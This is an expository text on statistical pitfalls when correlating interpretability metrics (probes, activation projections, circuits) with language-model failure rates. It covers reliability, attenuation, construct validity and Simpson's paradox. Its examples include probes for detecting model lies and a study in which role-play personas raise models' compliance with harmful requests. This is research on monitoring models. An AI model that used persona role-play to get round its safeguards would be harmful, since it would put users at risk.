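# Statistical pitfalls in linking a model's internal measurements to its failure rates

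## How an internal measurement is tied to a failure rate

When a large language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are called activations, and they change from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Interpretability research examines activations and weights to learn how a model produces its behaviour. Papers in this field often report that a quantity computed from activations or weights predicts the model's failure rate, the share of attempts on which the model gives a wrong, harmful or otherwise unwanted output.

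Developers usually learn how often a model fails by running it many times and checking its outputs. This is slow and can miss rare failures. If an internal measurement reliably predicted failures, developers could stop a bad attempt early, send a difficult question to a stronger model, or withhold a model that needs more safety training. Each decision requires a different kind of evidence, and a single reported correlation rarely supports all three.

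### Internal metrics

An internal metric is a number computed from a model's activations or weights. The most common is the score from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations, usually by logistic regression. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned coefficients. If researchers trained the probe on correct and incorrect answers, the score estimates the probability of an error.

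A projection needs only a direction v, which is a list with one number for each activation, scaled so that the squares of the numbers sum to 1. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activations in one set of texts from the average in another. The projection h·v is the sum of each activation in h times the matching number in v. With two activations instead of thousands, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

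Attention entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It is 2 bits when the model divides its attention equally among four tokens and zero when all the attention is on one. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares attention entropy with probes for detecting false statements. The probes reached an accuracy of at least 0.80 on every natural-language benchmark, whereas attention entropy stood out from the other, near-chance methods on only one.

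Some metrics require no prompts. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) examines it as a warning of a different kind of failure, the collapse of a training run, and finds it ambiguous because training was stable at a value of 7.5 in one experiment, while a value around 2.5 preceded failure in another. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports better results with a more complex function of the weights, which correlates strongly with the quality of large vision and language models and requires no training or test data.

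### How a typical study proceeds

Most studies record activations, reduce them to one number, label the outcomes and report how closely the number is associated with the outcomes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics and programming problems, recording activations at the last few tokens of each prompt, before the model began its answer. They had each model attempt every problem several times (50 for the smaller Qwen models and 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B) and used the share of correct attempts as its success rate on that problem. They then trained a linear probe to predict the success rate from the activations. On a set of mathematics competition problems, the rank correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.64 for two Qwen models and 0.40 for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting.

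Reducing the internal measurements to one number involves many choices. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched over layers, token positions and a setting that limits the size of the coefficients. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) follows the common practice of fitting a separate probe at every layer, scoring each one by cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating), and keeping the layer with the best average score. The metric in the final results is therefore often the best of dozens of candidates.

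### Correlation, AUROC, intervals and confounders

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, gives the standard formula, which is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Suppose a metric takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five prompts, and the model's failure rates on them are 10%, 30%, 20%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying each prompt's two deviations from the averages and adding the products gives 80. The squared deviations sum to 10 for the metric and 1,000 for the failure rates, so r = 80 / √(10 × 1,000) = 0.8. The square of r, here 0.64, is the share of the variance in failure rates that a straight-line fit to the metric accounts for. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, which makes it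 less sensitive to a few extreme values.

When the outcome is either success or failure, papers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. Ranking at chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, three failures with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two successes with scores of 0.5 and 0.2 make six pairs. The failure scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the same quantity is used in medicine to judge diagnostic tests, with diseased and healthy people in place of failures and successes.

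A confidence interval expresses how far an estimate might move with a different sample. If a model complies with 10 of 20 harmful requests, its measured rate is 50%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 28% to 72%. If it complies with 220 of 440, the rate is still 50%, but the interval shrinks to between 45% and 55%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value over many valid applications, but that this gives no probability for any single interval. They define the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the assumption of no association. A small p-value may therefore mean that the association is real or that one of the other assumptions is false.

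A confounder is a third variable that is associated with both the predictor and the outcome but does not lie on a causal path between them. D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues (2024), in *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, point out that smoking correlates with alcohol intake although smoking does not cause alcoholism. As a numerical example, suppose a model fails on 10% of 100 short prompts and 60% of 100 long ones, regardless of the metric's value, and the metric is high on 20 of the short prompts and 80 of the long ones. The 100 prompts with a high metric then include 2 + 48 = 50 failures, and the 100 with a low metric include 8 + 12 = 20. Failures are two and a half times as common when the metric is high, yet within each length group the failure rate does not depend on the metric. The metric could still be used to forecast failures on the same mixture of prompts, but it would be a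 mistake to treat it as a sign of faulty reasoning.

### Four levels of analysis

Researchers can compute the same statistic over different kinds of data point, and the claim that it supports changes accordingly.

| Level | One data point | Claim | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One attempt by one model at one task | This run will fail | Stop or review the attempt |
| Prompt | One prompt, with a failure rate over repeated attempts | This prompt is hard for the model | Spend more computation or switch models |
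| Experimental condition | One context, with a failure rate over many test questions | This context is risky | Watch the conversation more closely |
| Model | One model, with a failure rate over a benchmark | This model is less safe | Inspect the model before release |

A measurement can be associated with failure across tasks but not among runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two programming tasks that one AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs. They call this the pooled AUROC because it mixes runs from different tasks. Within either task, every run has the same score, so all comparisons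 are ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. They call one model paired with one task a unit, and the AUROC for comparisons inside a unit the within-task AUROC. This predictor could help someone decide how to allocate computation between tasks, but it can't help them choose which attempts at the same task to stop.

The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues are prompt-level measurements for a similar reason. They use activations from before the answer begins, so every run of the same prompt receives the same score. A measurement can distinguish between those runs only if it is taken during each run. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared pairs of answers to the same logic question, one correct and one incorrect. It applied a probe to the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before either answer had stated a conclusion. The probe scored the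 correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs that it had not trained on. Question difficulty cannot explain that figure, since both answers in a pair faced the same question. The result comes from one small model on one family of logic puzzles, and Kirin could not establish it on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

Comparisons between whole models usually have few data points. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, for each of 14 models. Models with a larger distance tended to comply less often with harmful requests. Pearson's r was −0.546 (p = 0.043), but Spearman's correlation on the same models was −0.423 (p = 0.13). Only the Pearson correlation is significant at the customary 0.05 threshold, and each compliance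 rate is based on only 20 requests. Messenger describes the signal as moderate.

### The Assistant Axis study

The experimental condition is the least familiar of the four levels, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a large and clear example. Chat models normally speak as a helpful AI assistant but can take on other characters. The researchers prompted each of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and generated 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged which responses really expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those responses to get a vector for each role. To get the direction they call the Assistant Axis, they subtracted the mean of the vectors for full role-play from the model's average activation in its default character.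 The higher the projection onto this axis, the more the model's activations resemble those of the default Assistant rather than other characters.

To link this metric with harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 questions unrelated to the role or the harmful request that followed, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They averaged the activations over the model's response in each opening turn and projected the average onto the axis. They then followed each opening turn with 440 different harmful requests, each in a separate conversation, which produced 1.21 million second responses for one model. A language model labelled the harmful responses. In an earlier experiment, its labels had agreed with a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples. Each data point therefore pairs one projection with the harmful-response rate over 440 requests, and the projection comes from a turn that ended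 before the harmful request.

The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, with p < 0.001. Lu and colleagues report them as positive numbers, although a higher projection went with less harm, so they are best read as the strength of the link between harm and distance from the Assistant. Squaring the correlations shows that the projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful-response rates. The p-value is weaker evidence than it appears, because the opening turns come in groups of ten that share a role prompt, so they are not independent.

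Much of the remaining variance depends on who the character is. Lu and colleagues note that "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the demon produces more harmful responses. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, reports that personas near the Assistant rarely complied with harmful requests, while some distant ones complied at substantial rates and others did not. Plotted, such data form a wedge, narrow at the Assistant end and wide at the other. A correlation coefficient does not show the most useful feature of this pattern, which is that a projection near the Assistant end is good evidence of low risk, while a distant one leaves the risk uncertain.

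The design supports the claim that a model is more likely to answer harmful requests after some opening turns than after others. It cannot show which of the 440 requests will succeed, since the analysis averages over them, and it does not rank the three models by safety. The correlation also cannot separate the projection from the role prompt, which influences both the activations in the first turn and the answers in the second. Lu and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by pushing activations along the axis, but that is evidence about control rather than prediction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later extended the axis to nine languages.

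### Where the inference can fail

A correlation like this one may not support a conclusion about failure, for several reasons. The projection may be unstable across measurements, or it may reflect a theatrical writing style more than distance from the Assistant. Averaging over questions and pooling over prompts can create an association that does not hold within any single task. A difficult task may both alter the activations and cause the failure. Someone who saw only the prompt, or only the model's text, might predict the outcome just as well. Researchers may have picked the layer or the direction using the same data they later used to test it. A random direction might score nearly as high, and another reasonable analysis of the same data might give a different answer. With a dozen models, one or two can determine the sign of a correlation. A metric that passes all these checks may still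 fail on new models or in another laboratory, or may predict a behaviour without providing a way to change it.

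## Whether the metric is reliable and measures what its name says

An internal metric's score depends on choices the researcher could have made differently, such as which texts they used to build the direction, how they worded the prompt, which token they read and which random seed they set before training the probe. The metric can still look exact, because running the same model on the same prompt with the same settings gives the same activations apart from rounding. The more the score changes with the researcher's choices, the weaker its correlation with the failure rate will tend to be.

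### Reliability

Psychologists developed classical test theory to deal with the same problem in mental tests. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a person, or here a prompt, would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(T) / Var(X). If a metric's true scores have a variance of 4 across prompts and its errors have a variance of 1, its reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. (Item response theory, a later framework, also gives each question its own difficulty.)

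Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability by comparing two measurements. They can score the same prompts again with a new seed, a paraphrase or a neighbouring token, and correlate the two sets of scores. If each score is an average over many items, they can split the items into random halves and correlate the halves. An average over half the items is less reliable than one over all of them, so they apply the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. A correlation of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full measurement.

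Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied the split-half idea to directions in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and set aside 15 topics for the final test. They built one sentiment direction from about half of those 15 topics and another from the rest, then compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over 100 random splits in each of four models, the average similarity at the last token ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 for English, but only from 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. In the model that averaged 0.101, a probe at the same layer still classified the sentiment of new Yoruba messages with 62.5% accuracy. Above-chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that another sample of texts would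 produce the same direction.

Directions taken from a probe's coefficients tend to be less stable than differences between averages. Said and colleagues found this in all 23 comparisons they could make. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a reason: a classifier may put weight on an activation only to cancel noise shared with more informative ones. Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between a probe's coefficients and the pattern that actually separated the two classes was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. Small training sets add to the problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits 2,049 coefficients to 64 examples, so it retrains each probe on 200 random resamples and treats a direction as stable only if the average similarity to the original exceeds 0.8.

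Rewording affects some metrics more than others. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction has an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on its original kind of question and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Those questions were new as well as reworded, so wording alone may not explain the drop. *Did you lie?* (2026) examines a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its own honesty. Three wordings of the follow-up gave median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. These similar results are reassuring about the method, but three probes can be equally accurate and still flag different answers. Correlating their scores would show how closely they agree.

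### Dividing the error among its sources

A retest over seeds says nothing about paraphrases, and a split over prompts says nothing about layers. Generalisability theory extends classical test theory by estimating how much variance each source contributes. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a formula that carries over to internal metrics. For ranking prompts with a score averaged over n_s seeds and n_l layers, the generalisability coefficient is

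G = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_ps / n_s + σ²_pl / n_l + σ²_e / (n_s × n_l))

Here σ²_p is the variance between prompts, σ²_ps is the variance from changes in prompts' relative scores between seeds, σ²_pl is the variance from such changes between layers, and σ²_e is the remaining variance.

Suppose a pilot study estimates these four variances at 4, 2, 6 and 4. With one seed and one layer, G = 4/16 = 0.25. Averaging ten seeds at one layer raises G only to 0.38, while averaging four layers with one seed raises it to 0.47, so measuring more layers is the better use of effort. Researchers can also choose one layer in advance and limit their claim to it, in which case differences between layers no longer count as error.

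*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the same method to rankings of models, using safety scores from five models, each tested on four benchmarks with four kinds of scaffold (the software around a model that manages its prompts and tools). G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. About 59% of the variance came from the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that a model's relative safety depended on the benchmark. Even with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected G was only 0.51. These are behavioural scores, the kind of outcome that an internal metric is supposed to predict. If the safety ranking of models changes with the benchmark, a metric that predicts the ranking on one benchmark has not been shown to predict safety in general.

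### The variance analysis of circuit discovery

Some internal measurements are structures instead of single scores. A circuit, for example, is a small set of a network's connections, or edges, that accounts for one behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers give each edge an importance score by replacing its signal with the signal from an altered prompt and recording how much the output changes. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the most important edges. Exact scoring is slow, so most work uses edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the scores from gradients.

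In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the circuit found depends on the data. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with a year later than the one given. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

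The average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799, and drawing a fresh dataset from the same generator gave 0.790. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The choice of settings could matter more than the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an index of 0.086, although both circuits reproduced the full model's output about equally well.

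Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the edge scores. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging can reduce this noise considerably. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But the method keeps some edges and drops others, so even a small change in the average can move a borderline edge across the cutoff. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so these circuits may share a stable core that it does not reveal. A metric such as "the share of the circuit that is active" would also be unstable, so anyone who uses one should rebuild the circuit on resampled data before correlating the metric with failures.

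### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Charles Spearman worked out the effect of measurement error on correlations in 1904. Let X be the metric and Y the failure rate, each with its own true score and error, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T_X, T_Y). They do add to the variances. In the formula for Pearson's r, error therefore leaves the covariance alone and enlarges the standard deviations that divide it. The standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores, which gives

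r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_X × reliability_Y)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.355. The metric then appears to account for 13% of the variance in failure rates instead of 36%.

Measured failure rates are also imperfectly reliable, because each comes from a finite number of runs. Suppose prompts have true failure rates that average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The reliability of the measured rates is then about 0.49 with 5 runs per prompt and about 0.90 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues made fewer attempts per problem with GPT-OSS-20B than with the Qwen models. If their problems had a similar spread, going from 50 attempts to 5 would by itself lower a correlation of 0.64 to about 0.47. Part of the gap between the Qwen models' correlation of 0.64 and GPT-OSS-20B's 0.40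 could therefore come from noise in the measured rates.

Adding prompts does not remove the downward bias in the correlation. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, make this point about psychology experiments, where more participants reduce the random error in a correlation but only more trials per participant remove the bias. With many prompts and few runs on each, researchers get a narrow confidence interval around a value that is too low. The formula also fails when the errors in the metric and the failure rate are related. If both come from the same few runs, chance variation can shift them together and inflate the correlation.

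Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability_X × reliability_Y) gives only an estimate of the true correlation. In small samples it can be far off, because the reliabilities are also estimates. In the example above, if the sample reliabilities were 0.25 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 1.06, which is impossible. Rouder and colleagues simulated realistic experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, with 10% of them above 1.

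A corrected correlation therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, provides one that requires only published summary statistics. For an observed correlation of 0.6, two five-item scales with reliabilities of 0.5 and samples of 100, the usual interval runs from 0.95 to 1, and Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1. For measurements computed from trained models, *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small.

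### Strong average effects and poor rankings

Interpretability researchers often choose a direction because it separates two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, by a wide margin. Results in psychology suggest that this is weak evidence that the direction can rank prompts within a group. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven cognitive tasks and repeated them three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. Almost everyone shows the effect, but its reliability as a measure of individuals was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. In the Navon task, people respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that make it up. The average advantage was about the same size in both sessions, but its reliability as a measure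 of individuals was zero.

An experiment gives a clear average effect when everyone responds alike, but ranking people requires them to differ by more than the measurement error. Subtracting one condition's score from the other's makes ranking harder, because it removes much of the variation between people and keeps the errors of both measurements. For example, if two scores have equal variances, a reliability of 0.8 each and a correlation of 0.7, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33.

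A probe can behave in the same way. Suppose it gives harmful prompts an average score of 5 and harmless prompts an average of 1, with a true variance of 0.05 within each group and an error variance of 0.25. It will separate the groups almost perfectly. But its reliability among the harmful prompts is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17, so it would be of little use for predicting which of them the model will comply with. The distance between harmful and harmless activations that Messenger compared across 14 models is also a difference between two conditions. A large distance in every model would show that the models distinguish the two kinds of request, but ranking the models by distance requires that their order stay the same when the measurements are repeated.

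Redesigning a task can make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned decision-conflict tasks that ranked people reliably in under 100 trials each. Researchers who want to rank prompts could similarly choose directions along which prompts in the same group vary widely, instead of directions that separate the groups.

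### Construct validity

A measurement can be highly reliable and still measure something other than what it is named for. Said and colleagues found an example in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they averaged activations over all the tokens of Yoruba messages, the most repeatable sentiment direction in any layer had a split-half similarity of 0.943. But that direction was almost identical to one that separated long sentences from short ones (similarity 0.997), so choosing the layer by reliability alone would have produced a measure of sentence length.

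Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. In psychology, the idea comes largely from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) credits them with treating validity as something researchers keep testing rather than establish once. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a practical test, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to compare 56 AI benchmarks. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and tabulate all the correlations. Different methods of measuring one property should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than measurements of different properties do (discriminant evidence). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of depression and anxiety, which occur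 together so often that a questionnaire about anxiety can appear to work when it mainly measures depression.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested whether three measures of a model's confidence agree: the confidence it states, what a probe reads from its activations, and how much its answers agree when it answers the same question ten times. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other two. Three ways of asking for it also correlated weakly with one another, between −0.07 and 0.25. One cause may be that about 87% of the ratings on the 0-to-100 scale were 90 or higher, which leaves little variance. The probe and the agreement among answers correlated moderately in most tests, but this is weaker support than it seems because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict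 that agreement.

Disagreement between metrics is informative only if each is reliable. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports reliabilities of at least 0.984 for six measures of novelty and diversity in creative writing, but only moderate agreement between them. Noise is too small to explain this disagreement, so the measures must capture partly different things.

### What geometric hallucination metrics respond to

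Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by a language model. Several proposed hallucination detectors summarise the geometry of the model's activations as it processes an answer. The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' activation vectors span, matrix entropy measures how evenly those vectors spread across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

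*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested all three on Llama 3.1 8B with answers written from a template. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events and counting words. Some answers gave a wrong number, some responded to a different question (irrelevance), and some repeated themselves with conflicting numbers (incoherence). The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault at the best-performing layer. For single domains, that layer is in brackets.

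| Metric | Wrong, maths | Wrong, history | Wrong, counting | Wrong, all domains | Irrelevant, all domains | Incoherent, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 (30) | 0.69 (16) | 0.53 (14) | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 (30) | 0.56 (16) | 0.53 (30) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Attention score | 0.86 (31) | 0.75 (16) | 0.65 (16) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

These metrics have poor discriminant validity as measures of factual error. Over all domains, each one detects irrelevant answers much better than wrong ones. The best metric and the best layer also change with the subject of the question. For incoherence, the hidden score has an AUROC of 0.03, which means that the score is nearly always lower for an incoherent answer than for a correct one. A detector with a threshold on this score would therefore rate incoherent answers as the safest. This is probably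 because repeated text produces nearly parallel vectors, which span little volume.

Yeats and colleagues improved the detection of wrong answers by comparing each response's score with the scores of the same response after small changes to its number. At the mildest level of error, this raised the hidden score's AUROC across all domains from 0.56 to 0.96. The comparison probably works because the altered versions share the original's question and wording, so most of the remaining difference comes from the number. The method requires knowing which tokens hold the answer and how to alter them sensibly, which is easy for a year or a product but much harder for a paragraph of advice.

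### Knowledge recall and truth

A probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers can pick up a property that only accompanies correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this property is often knowledge recall. A model asked for the birthplace of a person it has never learned about may guess wrongly. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a lot about him and his name often appears with the city. Both answers are false, but the model produces the second one much as it would recall a fact.

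To separate the two cases, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Probes on the last token's activations distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93 in LLaMA and 0.92 in Mistral. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.63.

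The sorting rule guarantees some similarity between associated errors and correct answers, since it selects errors in which the model relied heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same similarity when they altered parts of the network that the rule did not use. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above chance, so the activations may contain some information about truth beyond recall.

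Calling such a probe a truth detector has practical consequences because its overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test. In LLaMA's results, 16% of the errors were associated errors. With that mix, a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. If half the errors were associated, the same probe would have an overall AUROC of 0.81. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the most obscure. A probe tested mostly on obscure subjects would therefore look better than it would perform in a product whose users mainly ask about famous people.

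### Measurement invariance

Comparing models raises the question of whether equal scores mean the same thing in each. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, calls this property measurement invariance and treats it as a precondition for any valid comparison between groups. A simple model of a score is

score = intercept + loading × true level + error

Suppose the intercept is 1 in model A and 3 in model B, and the loading is 2 in both. A score of 5 then corresponds to a true level of 2 in A but 1 in B. Equal loadings, which psychologists call metric invariance, let us compare how strongly the property relates to other things in the two models. Comparing average levels also requires equal intercepts, which is called scalar invariance. Both presuppose configural invariance, where the same indicators reflect the same property in each model.

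To test for invariance, researchers need several indicators of the property in every group. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) tests the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire this way. A fit index on which 1 is perfect was 0.974 when the researchers required only the same structure in both versions, 0.971 when they also required equal loadings, and 0.964 when they added equal intercepts. Because the fit hardly worsened, they concluded that comparing average scores between the two versions was reasonable.

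There is little reason to assume that internal metrics are invariant across models. Models differ in how many activations they have and how large those activations are, and researchers usually build a separate direction for each model. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Messenger did, puts the scores in a common unit, but one standard deviation may still represent different amounts of the property in different models. Researchers could test this by building several probes per model from different texts and checking whether the probes' loadings match across models. For forecasting, a more direct check is whether the same score corresponds to the same failure rate in every model. *Measured or Real?* advises comparing models only within the same prompt setting, on a set of prompt configurations they all share, and not ranking any pair for which the data are too weak.

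## What averaging and pooling across prompts do to an association

Averaging and pooling can strengthen, remove or reverse the association between a metric and failure, so the association can be misleading even when the metric is reliable and valid.

### Ecological correlation

An ecological correlation is a correlation between averages for groups instead of values for individuals. Social scientists once used such correlations to draw conclusions about people, because they often had data on areas but not on the individuals living there. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested this practice with the 1930 United States census. The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was 0.118 among individuals, but −0.526 between the percentages for the 48 states and −0.619 between those for nine larger regions. Immigrants were more likely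 than other residents to be illiterate, but they probably tended to settle in states where literacy was high. The correlation between race and illiteracy stayed positive but rose from 0.203 among individuals to 0.773 between states and 0.946 between regions.

Robinson gave an equation connecting the two kinds of correlation, which we can rearrange as

r_individual = η_X × η_Y × r_between + √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²) × r_within

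Here η_X² is the share of the variance in X that lies between groups, η_Y² is the same share for Y, and r_within is the average correlation inside the groups. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each variable lies between groups, that r_between is −0.6 and that r_within is 0.2. The individual correlation is then 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.12. It is positive even though the group averages have a strong negative correlation, because r_between has a weight of only 0.1.

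### Averaging the outcomes

The correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 that Lu and colleagues found between the Assistant Axis and harmful behaviour are ecological on the outcome side, since each data point pairs one projection with a rate over 440 requests. All 440 responses in a condition share the same projection, so none of the metric's variance lies within conditions. This makes η_X equal to 1 and removes the second term of the equation. If we code a harmful response as 1 and any other as 0, the variance of single responses is p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. The part of it that lies between conditions is the variance of the conditions' failure rates. Therefore

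r_single = r_average × SD(condition rates) / √(p(1 − p))

If failure rates have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across conditions, a correlation of 0.5 across conditions falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4, or about 0.13, across single responses. The share of variance that the metric accounts for falls from 25% to under 2%.

The correlation drops because most of the variation in single responses comes from differences between the 440 requests and from chance, not because the metric is worse. In the same example, even a metric that matched the conditions' failure rates perfectly would correlate at only 0.25 with single responses. The slope stays the same at both levels. A condition whose projection is one standard deviation further from the Assistant has an expected failure rate of 25% instead of 20%. Papers should report this difference in risk alongside the correlation, because people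 need it to decide which conversations to watch.

Grouping data points into bins has a similar effect. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, examined whether language models are more often correct when they assign a higher probability to their whole answer. For one model on a set of competition mathematics problems, they divided the answers into ten equal-sized bins and found a nearly perfect correlation between the bins' average log-probability and their accuracy. However, ten averages that lie close to a straight line give a correlation near 1 even if the line is shallow. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 70% in the lowest bin to 88% in the highest, and the bins were evenly spaced in average log-probability, the correlation would be 1 across bins but about 0.14 across single answers, each assigned its bin's average log-probability.

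### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association in the combined data has the opposite sign inside every group. The table gives invented failure counts for a model on 200 prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Failures when the metric is low | Failures when the metric is high |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Mathematics | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both together | 20 of 100 (20%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

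When the metric is high, the model fails about twice as often overall but less often within each kind of prompt. The reversal occurs because mathematics prompts are harder and make up 80 of the 100 prompts with a high metric. A developer who used the bottom row to decide which mathematics answers to review first would start with those where the metric is high, which are less likely to be failures.

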